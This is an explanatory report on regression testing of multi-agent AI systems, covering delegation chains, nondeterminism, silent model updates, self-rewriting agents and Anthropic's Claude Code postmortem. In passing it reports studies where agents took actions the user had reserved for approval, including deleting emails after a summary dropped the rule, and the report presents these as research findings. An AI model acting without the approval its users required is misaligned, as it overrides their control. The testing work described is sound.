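# Regression testing of multi-agent AI systems: evaluating whole delegation chains

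## Agent groups, delegation chains and regressions

Regression testing means re-running a set of tests after every change to software to check whether the change broke something that used to work. In a multi-agent AI system, several language models, each with its own instructions and tools, pass work to one another. Regressions in such a system are hard to catch because a new prompt or model in one place can alter what happens several steps away. A team can change one agent, see it pass all its own tests, and still release a group that behaves worse than before.

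### Agents and their harnesses

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a language model that pursues a task in several steps, using tools and instructions that surrounding software supplies. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe those steps as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats the cycle. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent, so a single prompt that sorts an email into a folder would not qualify.

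The *harness* is the software around the model. It holds the prompts, memory and tools, and the code that routes and checks the model's outputs. When the model writes a request to look up an order, the harness runs the lookup and puts the result into the model's next input. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the tools and memory attached to it, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The wider sense suits testing better because, as Anthropic points out, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a model and a harness together. A *component* is any part that a team can change separately: a model, a prompt, a tool, a memory store, a routing rule or a whole agent.

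Each run can leave a *trace*, the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and handoffs. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, record traces using OpenTelemetry, a common standard for logging what distributed software does. Each trace covers one user input and the agent's response, with a separate timed entry for each significant operation, such as reading memory or calling a tool. The result is separate from the trace. An agent may end its run by writing that it has booked a flight, but testers need to look for the reservation in the airline's database to confirm it.

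### Handoffs and delegation chains

A *handoff* is one transfer of a task or of control from one agent to another, including the accompanying message. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a software kit in which the model transfers control by calling a tool. To hand off to a Refund Agent, for example, it calls transfer_to_refund_agent, and that specialist takes over the conversation. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with a manager that calls a specialist, gets a result back and writes the reply itself. The kit uses "handoff" only when control moves, but this report uses it for both cases because both pass a task and a message between agents.

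An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one. The lead agent reads the user's question, forms a plan and saves it to memory, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It then creates subagents, each with its own search task and context. They search separately and report back, and the lead agent decides whether it has enough information or needs another round of searches. Finally, a citation agent matches the claims to their sources. The *delegation chain* is the full sequence of handoffs, from the user's request to the last action on it and back.

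How well subagents do their work depends largely on the instructions they receive. Anthropic's lead agent at first sent short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent researched the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic fixed this by having the lead agent specify an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task.

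Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. They warn that in a chain from A to B to C, a small mismatch of intent can spread far along the chain, because each agent complies with any request that doesn't violate a hard safety rule. A worker that receives the task without its limits can act with more authority than the user gave.

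### Three shapes of agent group

A test suite can cover every delegation chain only if the chains can be listed, and that depends on who or what decides which agent runs next.

In a fixed pipeline, the developer decides in code which agent runs next. Microsoft's *Understand agent orchestration* describes the basic version, in which each agent's output goes to the next agent in a set order. Testers can list the chains in advance because there is only one, or one for each branch if the pipeline branches. The messages between agents still vary from run to run.

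In an orchestrator-worker system, a model decides which agents work, and in what order, while the system is running. Microsoft's software offers this under the name "magentic". Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a manager agent that turns the goal into a plan, assigns work to specialists, checks progress after each round and replans when the team stalls. The developer chooses the specialists and sets caps. The sample code has two specialists, a researcher and a coder, and a cap of ten rounds. If the manager picks one specialist per round and may stop after any round, there are 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 possible orders of work. A team could list them all, but few teams would test every one. Anthropic's lead agent makes up its subagents and their tasks as it goes, so its possible delegation chains can't be listed in advance.

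The remaining shape is free conversation, in which the agents share one discussion and a "selector" model picks the next speaker based on what others have already said. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from workflows whose speaking order follows explicit rules in *FLARE*, a study of automated testing for agent groups. In free conversation, any agent may follow any other unless a rule forbids it, and the conversation may have no natural length. A tester can list the agents and the permitted pairs of speakers, but cannot usefully list the chains. *Coverage*, the share of a defined set of things that a test suite has exercised, therefore often has to count something smaller than a whole chain.

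Some systems sit in between. OpenAI's sample has a triage agent that can transfer a customer to a billing agent or a refund agent. A model chooses between them, but both options are written in the code, so the possible chains are as easy to list as those of a branching pipeline, provided no agent can hand the customer back to an earlier one.

Delegation between agents is less common than the volume of writing on it suggests, at least outside software development. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. The main exception was coding products, in which an orchestrator started workers in parallel. Some customer-facing systems had a router that passed the entire request to one specialist, often with only one agent active at a time. These findings come from conversations with companies rather than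 a survey, but they suggest that many business systems have chains short enough to list.

### A constructed example: the refund service

The following example is hypothetical, though it resembles the support desks in OpenAI's documentation. An online shop lets customers request refunds in a chat window, and up to three agents handle each request in a fixed order.

The intake agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and writes a short summary of the case. It hands the summary to the policy agent, which compares it with the shop's refund rules and decides whether the shop owes a refund, how much, and on what conditions. If the shop owes a refund, the policy agent hands its decision to the payments agent, which issues the money through a payment tool and sends the customer a confirmation. If not, the policy agent replies to the customer and the payments agent never runs, so there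 are two possible chains.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund, but asks the shop not to send it until the customer has confirmed a new bank card, because the old one no longer works. The request has a goal, the refund, and a condition on when to pay it. In a correct run, both reach the payments agent after two handoffs, and the agent waits for the customer's confirmation before paying.

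The team compares any changed version of this service with the accepted version, called the *baseline*. A *component test* runs one part in isolation with fixed inputs. For example, the team gives the payments agent a ready-made decision and checks that it requests the right amount. The team replaces the payment tool with a *stub*, a fixed substitute, so that no money moves. A *chain test* runs the customer's message through the complete chain. Both kinds of test need an *oracle* to decide whether the behaviour was correct, which may be a line of code, a person or another model.

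### Two assumptions that agents break

*CASPER* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which tests to re-run on systems built around language models, describes regression testing in ordinary software as looking for unintended changes in behaviour after a code change, with one failing test enough to indicate a regression. Developers usually arrange the tests as a pyramid, which Kohl and colleagues also apply to agents. The pyramid has many quick tests of small units at the bottom, then tests of how the units interact, then tests of the whole system. A failed check stops the release automatically. This works because the same input gives the same output and each test either passes or fails.

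Agents do not reliably give the same output for the same input. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, identify three causes: the model's computation is not reproducible bit for bit, the tools read data that changes, and a run of many steps rarely follows the same path twice. Switching off random sampling, so that the model always takes the most likely next token, helps with the first cause, but *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that outputs can still vary with how the provider's servers batch requests.

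Chains make this worse because the policy agent's input is whatever the intake agent wrote on that run, so even a perfectly repeatable policy agent would receive different text each time. A different path isn't necessarily worse, though. In Anthropic's research system, one agent might consult three sources and another ten, and both might reach the right answer.

The pass-or-fail assumption is wrong for a related reason. Each task has its own success rate. Anthropic's evaluation guide gives the example of 90% for one task and 50% for another. A test that passes in the morning can therefore fail in the afternoon even if nothing has changed, and a single result is only one sample from a success rate that nobody knows exactly.

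Two approaches partly address the problem. *CASPER* follows a proposal by Ma and colleagues to look for regressions in groups of related test cases instead of in single ones. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points to methods that check a property across runs instead of an exact output. For the refund service, one property could be that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid. Such checks handle differences in wording well, but a system can still satisfy the property on one run and violate it on the next.

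### Change, regression and chance variation

Suppose the shop's team rewrites the intake agent's prompt to get shorter summaries, and the summaries do get shorter. This *change* alters behaviour, but that alone makes nobody worse off. In the next round of tests, the service fails to refund a customer it refunded yesterday, but when the team runs the same request again, the refund goes through. The failure may be *chance variation*, the difference between runs of the same version, and the baseline may well fail on that request occasionally too. But if the shorter summaries leave out the customer's condition about the bank card more often than the old ones did, the team has a *regression*, which is a worsening, relative to the baseline, of behaviour that someone relies on.

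*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for regression testing of agents, defines a regression as a statistically significant degradation in quality. That works as a rule for raising an alarm, but it confuses a regression with the evidence for it, since significance depends on the number of runs. If the new prompt loses the condition slightly more often, customers are worse off even if the team hasn't run enough tests to notice. It seems clearer to say that a regression can exist without a test suite detecting it.

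### Emergent behaviour

Reid and colleagues use "emergent" for behaviour that arises from the interaction of agents and that no single agent exhibits in isolation. Anthropic, describing its research system, uses the word for behaviour that arises without specific programming, and gives the example that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably alter what the subagents do. For testing, it is more useful to define *emergent behaviour* more narrowly, as group behaviour that tests of the components in isolation neither show nor predict.

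Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a small case in which 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". A test of any one agent would have found nothing wrong with the name.

An endless loop between two sound agents also fits the definition. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers prompted two agents to relay each other's messages, and the agents continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. Each agent followed its instructions, and a test with one incoming message and one reply would have passed. The video-making program that Hui and colleagues describe got stuck for a less obvious reason. Its director agent was supposed to produce the video and then end the session, but a setting forbade any agent to speak twice in a row, so the director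 could never send the closing message. The agent was fine and the setting was reasonable for a conversation, but together they kept the program from finishing.

Emergent failures can still be foreseeable. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that looks for unbounded loops in source code without running it. Across 6,549 projects, it flagged 74 suspected cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them. Not all such loops involve two agents. The paper's main example is a single model call that repeats for as long as the model keeps requesting web searches, which a thorough component test could catch. The refund service cannot loop between agents because its handoffs only run forward.

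A rule lost in a summary is harder to classify. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. When the session grew too long, the software replaced the history with a summary. Before the summary, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After it, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule. The failure involves only one agent and its own memory, so a long enough test of that agent would show it, and it is therefore not emergent in the sense used here.

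The summary can also pass between two agents. The intake agent describes the broken kettle but omits the bank card. The policy agent then decides correctly and the payments agent pays correctly given the information they receive, so both pass their component tests. If the intake agent's tests check its summaries for conditions of that kind, they reveal the omission, which is an ordinary fault. Otherwise the intake agent passes too, and the early payment is emergent. The label depends on which tests a team has, which is a little awkward, but it does show where a new test would help.

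*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this kind of loss "constraint drift", in which a rule may remain in the opening prompt but no longer govern the action that matters. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often it leads to harm, using 600 office tasks in which the user had reserved certain actions for approval. A single agent with the same tasks and tools took a reserved action in at most 1% of them. Groups with one level of supervisors did so in 2.7%, and groups with three levels in 19.8%. The deeper groups also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth alone may not be the cause. Networks of equal peers stayed below 1%, so the rule is not always lost when agents hand work over. Testing only a single agent would still have greatly underestimated the rate in the three-level groups.

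An ordinary bug in one agent is not an emergent failure, however far its effects spread. Suppose the payments agent misreads "40.00" as 4,000 and sends the customer a hundred times too much. The failure appears at the end of the chain, but a component test with a fixed decision and a stubbed payment tool would reproduce it. One agent's error can still affect the agents after it. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

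## How a component changes without notice

A team usually re-runs its tests because it knows something has changed. When the shop's team rewrote the intake agent's prompt, it knew what to compare with the baseline and when to do it. Many changes to an agent group happen without such notice, and who can see them depends largely on who makes them.

| Who makes the change | Examples | Who can see it |
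|---|---|---|
| The team | A new prompt, tool, routing rule or choice of model | The team, in its version history, but often not its users |
| The model's provider or host | New weights, a safety filter, different hardware | The provider, and the team only if it reads an announcement or measures the effect |
| The system itself | Saved memories, a rewritten prompt, new skills (stored instructions for a kind of task) | Anyone who inspects the stored files, though no release step prompts anyone to look |

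### "Changing anything changes everything"

Engineers faced this problem before they built agents on language models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper from Google by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, summarizes it as "changing anything changes everything." In a model that predicts from several input signals, for example, a shift in the values of one signal may change the weights on all the others, so nobody can improve one input in isolation. The paper applies the same principle to training settings, data selection and nearly any other adjustment.

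Improving one system can cause errors in another that depends on it. Suppose one system produces a signal that is always too high, and a second system has learned to allow for that. If the first system's owners correct the signal without notice, the second system starts to make mistakes. Sculley and colleagues describe a common precaution, which is to keep using a frozen copy of the signal until the team has checked the new one, though the frozen copy may become stale in the meantime.

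The principle doesn't apply exactly to agents, because a hosted language model does not retrain when another component changes. But people design the prompts, checks and fallbacks around a model to suit its behavior, and these can stop working well when that behavior changes. "Everything" is also an exaggeration, since many changes have no noticeable effect.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people who build software-engineering agents, at 12 organisations, and a survey of 80. It reverses an old slogan to "change nothing, change everything", meaning that a team can leave its code, prompts and tools alone, yet the agent starts to plan or use its tools differently after the provider updates the model. One interviewee said that a new model version could make the whole system better or worse, and could make workarounds for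 the old model's weaknesses redundant. Another described fallbacks for a weak model that became "shackles" once the model improved. A third kept having to switch models, because a small one would suit a task best until an updated base model overtook it a few days later.

These are recollections rather than measurements, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. Some of the changes were also visible, because the team had chosen to move to a newer model.

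### Detecting a changed model from outside

A team reaches a hosted model through an API, the interface that accepts requests from other software. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Outsiders can check whether an endpoint has changed by running a benchmark on it repeatedly, but that is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method, which sends the endpoint the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply.

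The token carries little information. Before choosing it, however, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest 5 to 20. Retraining a model or storing its weights at lower precision typically shifts these numbers, even if the purpose of the change has nothing to do with the letter "x". Like other model outputs, the numbers also wobble when nothing has changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average each token's log probability over a group of replies and compare two groups:

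$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of different tokens that appear in the replies, and *ā* and *b̄* are a token's average log probabilities in the two groups. In laboratory tests on deliberately altered models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Running it hourly costs about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two alternatives the researchers tried.

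They then checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. At each point they compared two neighbouring groups of 24 replies. They flagged a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1 means, roughly, that the typical token had become 2.7 times more or less likely, so they did not flag small shifts.

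It flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. If each of the refund service's three agents used a different endpoint, and those endpoints changed at this rate, the service's team could expect two or three changes a year that it had not made.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay fixed because anyone can download them. The share is this high partly because most of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models. But these companies' endpoints also changed more often, with 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years of monitoring, compared with 3 in 11.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure combined. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no changes.

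In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of this confirms any particular change, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

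*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's reply. It uses prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable. With random sampling turned off, an unchanged model still alternates between the two because of small variations in its calculations, while a slightly altered model tends to settle on one. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes, one of which Together AI's public changelog confirms. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

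A component's behavior can change even when its model stays the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly samples short replies to a fixed set of prompts and checks whether their distribution has shifted. The test flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail's staff confirmed that they had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The paper also tracks one open-weight model, Kimi K2, at several hosts in November 2025. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, stayed stable, but nearly every check at DeepInfra registered a change, so a team using Kimi K2 there that month had no fixed baseline to test against.

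The reply to "x" can shift without any customer getting a worse answer, and evidence about behaviour that users would notice is thinner:

- In August 2025, an upgrade of Anthropic's serving software lowered the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 replies for 56.5 hours. The developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's notice, which mentions malformed responses and trouble with tool calls.
- Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.
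- Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between GPT-4 in March and in June 2023. People often cite this as a case of silent change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the two were explicitly different versions.

### What providers disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users' experience but is not publicly disclosed. The change can be to the weights, the system prompt, a safety classifier, the routing of requests or the amount of computation the model may use. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models, and seven hosts, on what an outsider can learn from public documents and ordinary API access.

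All nine companies put a version or date in their model names, but only five document a name that a customer can pin to one fixed snapshot. Aliases also create risk, because the provider can point these convenience names at a newer model. Only two companies publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. Eight keep a changelog, mostly for launches and prices. Three describe changes in how existing models behave according to the scorecard, or four according to the accompanying text.

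The model behind DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, while the alias stayed the same. A team that read DeepSeek's release notes would have known about the changes, but a program that requested deepseek-chat would have kept running with no sign of them.

Pinning a snapshot removes that surprise, but the customer still cannot verify what is running, because the model name in a reply is only the provider's own statement. Abraham and Bucknall found no company that lets an outsider confirm that the system answering a request, including its prompt and filters, is the one in the published safety evaluation. This seems to be a choice rather than a technical limit, at least for the weights. The host Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so a customer can check that two deployments are identical.

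One person scored the companies, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The scores measure disclosure, so a company that changes very little could still score poorly. Fireworks AI had the highest rate of suspected changes in the log-probability study and the lowest disclosure score among the hosts, but one company is too few to establish a link.

### Updates that a system makes to itself

Some agents rewrite their own instructions or save notes for later use, so a component can change between requests without anyone on the team editing it. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) introduces the term "update-induced regression" for an edit to a skill that disrupts behaviour the old version supported. The agent infers the edit from a few recent runs, but the edit applies to all later ones. A short edit can break one narrow behaviour, so neither the length of the skill nor an average score reliably reveals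 the damage.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tested two methods that automatically rewrite an agent's prompt as it works. Over two blocks of database questions, both methods added a standing instruction to explore the database and verify results interactively. In the next tasks, the user had left out a necessary detail, and the new instruction led the agent to search with its tools when it should have asked the user. Closely related tasks also interfered with each other. After the agent had adapted to two database topics, its score on a third fell by 3.5 under one method and 2.0 under the other.

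*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports similar losses whether the updates change an agent's workflow, skills, model or memory. Constraining the updates to preserve earlier abilities reduced the losses substantially.

Suppose the refund service's policy agent could save notes. After several refund requests for broken kettles, it might record that damaged goods always qualify for an immediate refund. If the next customer asked the shop to wait for a new bank card, a version of the agent that the team had never tested would handle the request. The team could keep the notes under version control and treat each one as a change, but it would then need to run its tests again whenever the agent saved a note.

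### The Claude Code postmortem

A team can also miss the effects of changes it makes itself. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected the related products Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

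| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Lower coding quality |

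Anthropic changed the reasoning effort deliberately and explained the change in a message inside the product. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. After further complaints, Anthropic reversed the change, which it now calls the wrong tradeoff. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026), published a week before the postmortem's final update for users, reported that Anthropic acknowledged the new default but denied that limited computing capacity was the reason for it.

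Reasoning settings can affect more than a model's speed and ability. Kaplan trained a small model on subtly harmful medical advice, and its answers barely changed as long as it reasoned first. The effect of the training appeared when reasoning was switched off. The experiment used deliberate retraining, so it doesn't explain the complaints about Claude Code, but it suggests that a model that passes a test at one reasoning setting may fail it at another.

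Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches recent conversations to make the next request cheaper, and drops them from the cache after a period of inactivity. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, after an hour's pause, when the software would have to process the conversation afresh anyway. Because of a bug, the code deleted it again on every later turn, and Claude continued with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing. The deletions also caused repeated cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits early.

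The instruction to write less was meant for Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic removed the instruction.

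These changes looked like one vague decline because each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Users who never left a session idle would not have triggered the deletion bug, and those who had set the effort level by hand would not have noticed the new default. Two changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and between 10 and 16 April none was active in up-to-date copies. Users also had another change to blame. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told users that Opus 4.6 had been setting its own amount of reasoning for each task since February. At first Anthropic could not easily separate the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback.

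At first, neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. One concerned message queuing on internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Of these checks, the end-to-end tests were the most similar to chain tests, but they missed the bug because it appeared only after an hour's pause.

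At least one outsider got a clearer picture from traces than from complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's postmortem does not verify every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found.

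Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build and that every change to Claude Code's system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Staff will also keep testing the effect of individual lines. Anthropic has added tools that make prompt changes easier to review and has told staff to restrict model-specific instructions to the intended model. Any change that might reduce intelligence will get a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release. Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. In a retrospective test with that access, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

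*Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control* (Panin, 2026) describes a pending class action in which customers accuse Anthropic of wrongfully degrading its paid plans between 4 March and 6 May, a period that runs past the last fix. In the postmortem, Anthropic denies that it ever intentionally degrades its models.

Willison (2026) read the postmortem as placing the fault in the harness, not the models. None of the three problems arose in a handoff, and a single agent could have had all of them, so the postmortem does not show a failure between agents. Some Reddit users described something closer to one. They complained that Claude Code delegated tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only detailed logs showed it. One of them warned that in an automated pipeline nobody would notice the loss of quality until "3 tasks downstream". The postmortem does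 not address this complaint, and InfoQ gives no measurements of how often it happened.

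## Why tests of each agent do not settle how the group behaves

The faults in Claude Code arose inside one agent's software, so a thorough enough test of that agent could have found them. A group is harder to test. When testers test one agent alone, they choose its inputs. In real use, many of its inputs come from other agents, and a change to any of those agents can change the inputs.

### The argument for testing agents separately

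Component tests are quick and cheap, and a failing one shows which part to fix. A team would like them to be enough, and there is a respectable argument that they are:

1. Each agent meets its specification, a description of what it should produce from a given kind of input.
2. The specifications cover everything that the agents pass to one another.
3. So the group meets its own specification.

The conclusion also requires that the agents' specifications together produce the right overall behaviour. In the refund service they do, at least on paper, because an accurate summary, a correct decision and a correct payment result in a correct refund.

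The argument works for a lot of ordinary software. A function that calculates sales tax takes a price and returns an amount, and the code that calls it uses only the amount. If a programmer replaces it with another function that returns the same amounts, the rest of the program works as before.

*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) adopts a numerical version of the argument. The paper is about choosing a model for each module of a system that combines several model calls. It treats the performance *p* of the whole as a function of the performance of its *L* modules:

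$$p = h(p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_L)$$

The paper assumes that *h* rises whenever any one module's performance rises, and that a better model in one module can only help the other modules. If both assumptions hold, a team can safely improve the system one module at a time. The paper makes them "for the sake of analysis", by analogy with computer hardware, where a better processor or more memory often improves the whole machine.

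Each part of a system can meet its specification while the whole system misses its own, even when the quantities are simple. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), which draws on twelve months of running such systems for businesses, reports that a model could stay within its own agreed service limits, for example on response time, and still make the agent miss its limit once other models were working in the same pipeline. Engineers can fix this for response times by setting limits for the parts that sum to the limit for the whole, but nobody has a comparable calculation for wording.

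### What free text carries

The argument fails when agents pass each other free text, as they usually do, because no specification covers everything a paragraph can contain. If the intake agent's specification requires only an accurate summary, a summary that leaves out the bank card still meets it. The team can add a rule about payment conditions, but that rule would not cover a customer who wants the refund only if the shop has no replacement in stock.

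The wording also affects the agent that reads it. When building its research system, Anthropic had an agent try out flawed tools and rewrite their descriptions. Later agents using the new descriptions finished their tasks in 40% less time because they avoided most mistakes.

A change to that system's lead agent can affect its subagents through the number it creates as well as through wording. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple queries, and agents distracted one another with too many updates. Anthropic then wrote rules into the prompts, such as one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding and more than ten subagents for complex research. A test that gives one subagent a fixed task would miss all of this. However, the account comes from engineers describing their own product, and it doesn't measure how often a change to the lead agent made the results worse.

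Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, analyse the effect mathematically for agents that take turns in a shared conversation. Updating one agent changes how often the conversation reaches each possible state, and so changes what the other agents read. Let *f* be any bounded measurement of the conversation's state, such as 1 if the text mentions the customer's condition and 0 if it does not. The average of *f* can then shift by no more than this:

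$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[f]\right| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{D}\,\max|f|$$

*D* measures how differently the updated agent writes in the situations that the old team reached, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. The bound is useful only for very small changes. At *γ* = 0.99, the factor in front of √*D* is about 140. The average of a measurement between 0 and 1 can't shift by more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing unless *D* is below about 0.00005. Most new prompts would probably produce a larger *D*.

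Xie and colleagues also consider a team that updates its agents one after another but judges every update on conversations recorded before the first. In the worst case, the allowance for error grows with the square of the number of agents, but only in proportion to that number if the team records new conversations after each update. For ten updates of equal size, the allowance is 55 units with the old recordings and 10 units with new ones. The fixed inputs of a component test resemble the old recordings because they also come from an earlier version of the group.

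### The refund service in numbers

Suppose that each agent in the refund service succeeds 95% of the time, given what it receives from agents that have done their own part correctly. A refund succeeds only if all three succeed:

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.857$$

About one refund in seven fails, although each agent fails only one time in twenty. Multiplying the agents' success rates to get this figure assumes that no agent repairs an earlier agent's mistake. It doesn't require the agents' failures to be independent, because each rate already depends on what came before.

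The team now installs a new policy agent that scores 97% on its own test. The new agent also writes up its decisions differently, in a smooth paragraph with the payment condition in the middle. The payments agent has not changed, but it misreads these summaries more often, and its success rate falls to 85%:

$$0.95 \times 0.97 \times 0.85 = 0.783$$

The success rate of the chain has fallen from 85.7% to 78.3%, or 74 more failures in every 1,000 refunds. The component tests do not detect this drop. The policy agent's score has gone up, and the payments agent still scores 95% because its test inputs are decisions in the old style. Multiplying the three test scores gives 87.5%, so the team would expect the chain's success rate to rise by 1.8 percentage points, when it has actually fallen by 7.4.

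A smaller drop in the payments agent's success rate, to 93%, would still cancel the whole benefit of the better policy agent. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* describes the assumption that fails here, which is that a better module can only help the others.

The team could fix the payments agent's test by feeding it decisions from the new policy agent. That would reveal the drop, but the test would then cover both agents, and the team would have to repeat it whenever the policy agent changed.

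### Contracts at each handoff

A good response to these problems is to stop passing free text between agents. A *contract* for a handoff sets out what the sending agent guarantees and what the receiving agent may assume, and ordinary code checks each message against it. If every guarantee satisfies the next agent's assumptions, the specifications once again cover what the agents pass on. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) traces this kind of reasoning in software engineering to work by Jones in 1983.

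In the refund service, the policy agent could fill in a record instead of writing a paragraph. The record would have an order number, an amount, a currency and a field for when to pay, which must contain either "now" or a named event. The harness would reject a record with an empty field or an amount above the price of the order. The payments agent would then receive the same format whichever policy agent filled it in. If that brought the payments agent back to 95%, the chain would reach the 87.5% predicted from the component tests.

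Contracts therefore restore the argument only for what the designers have listed and code can check. Code can check that the "when to pay" field is filled in, but not that the entry matches what the customer wrote. If the intake agent overlooks the bank card and enters "now", the record still passes every check. An unusual request may have no field. The designers can add a notes field, which brings back free text, or send unusual cases to a person, which is safer but costs more. A language model also does not always meet its guarantees, so someone still has to measure how often it fills in the record correctly.

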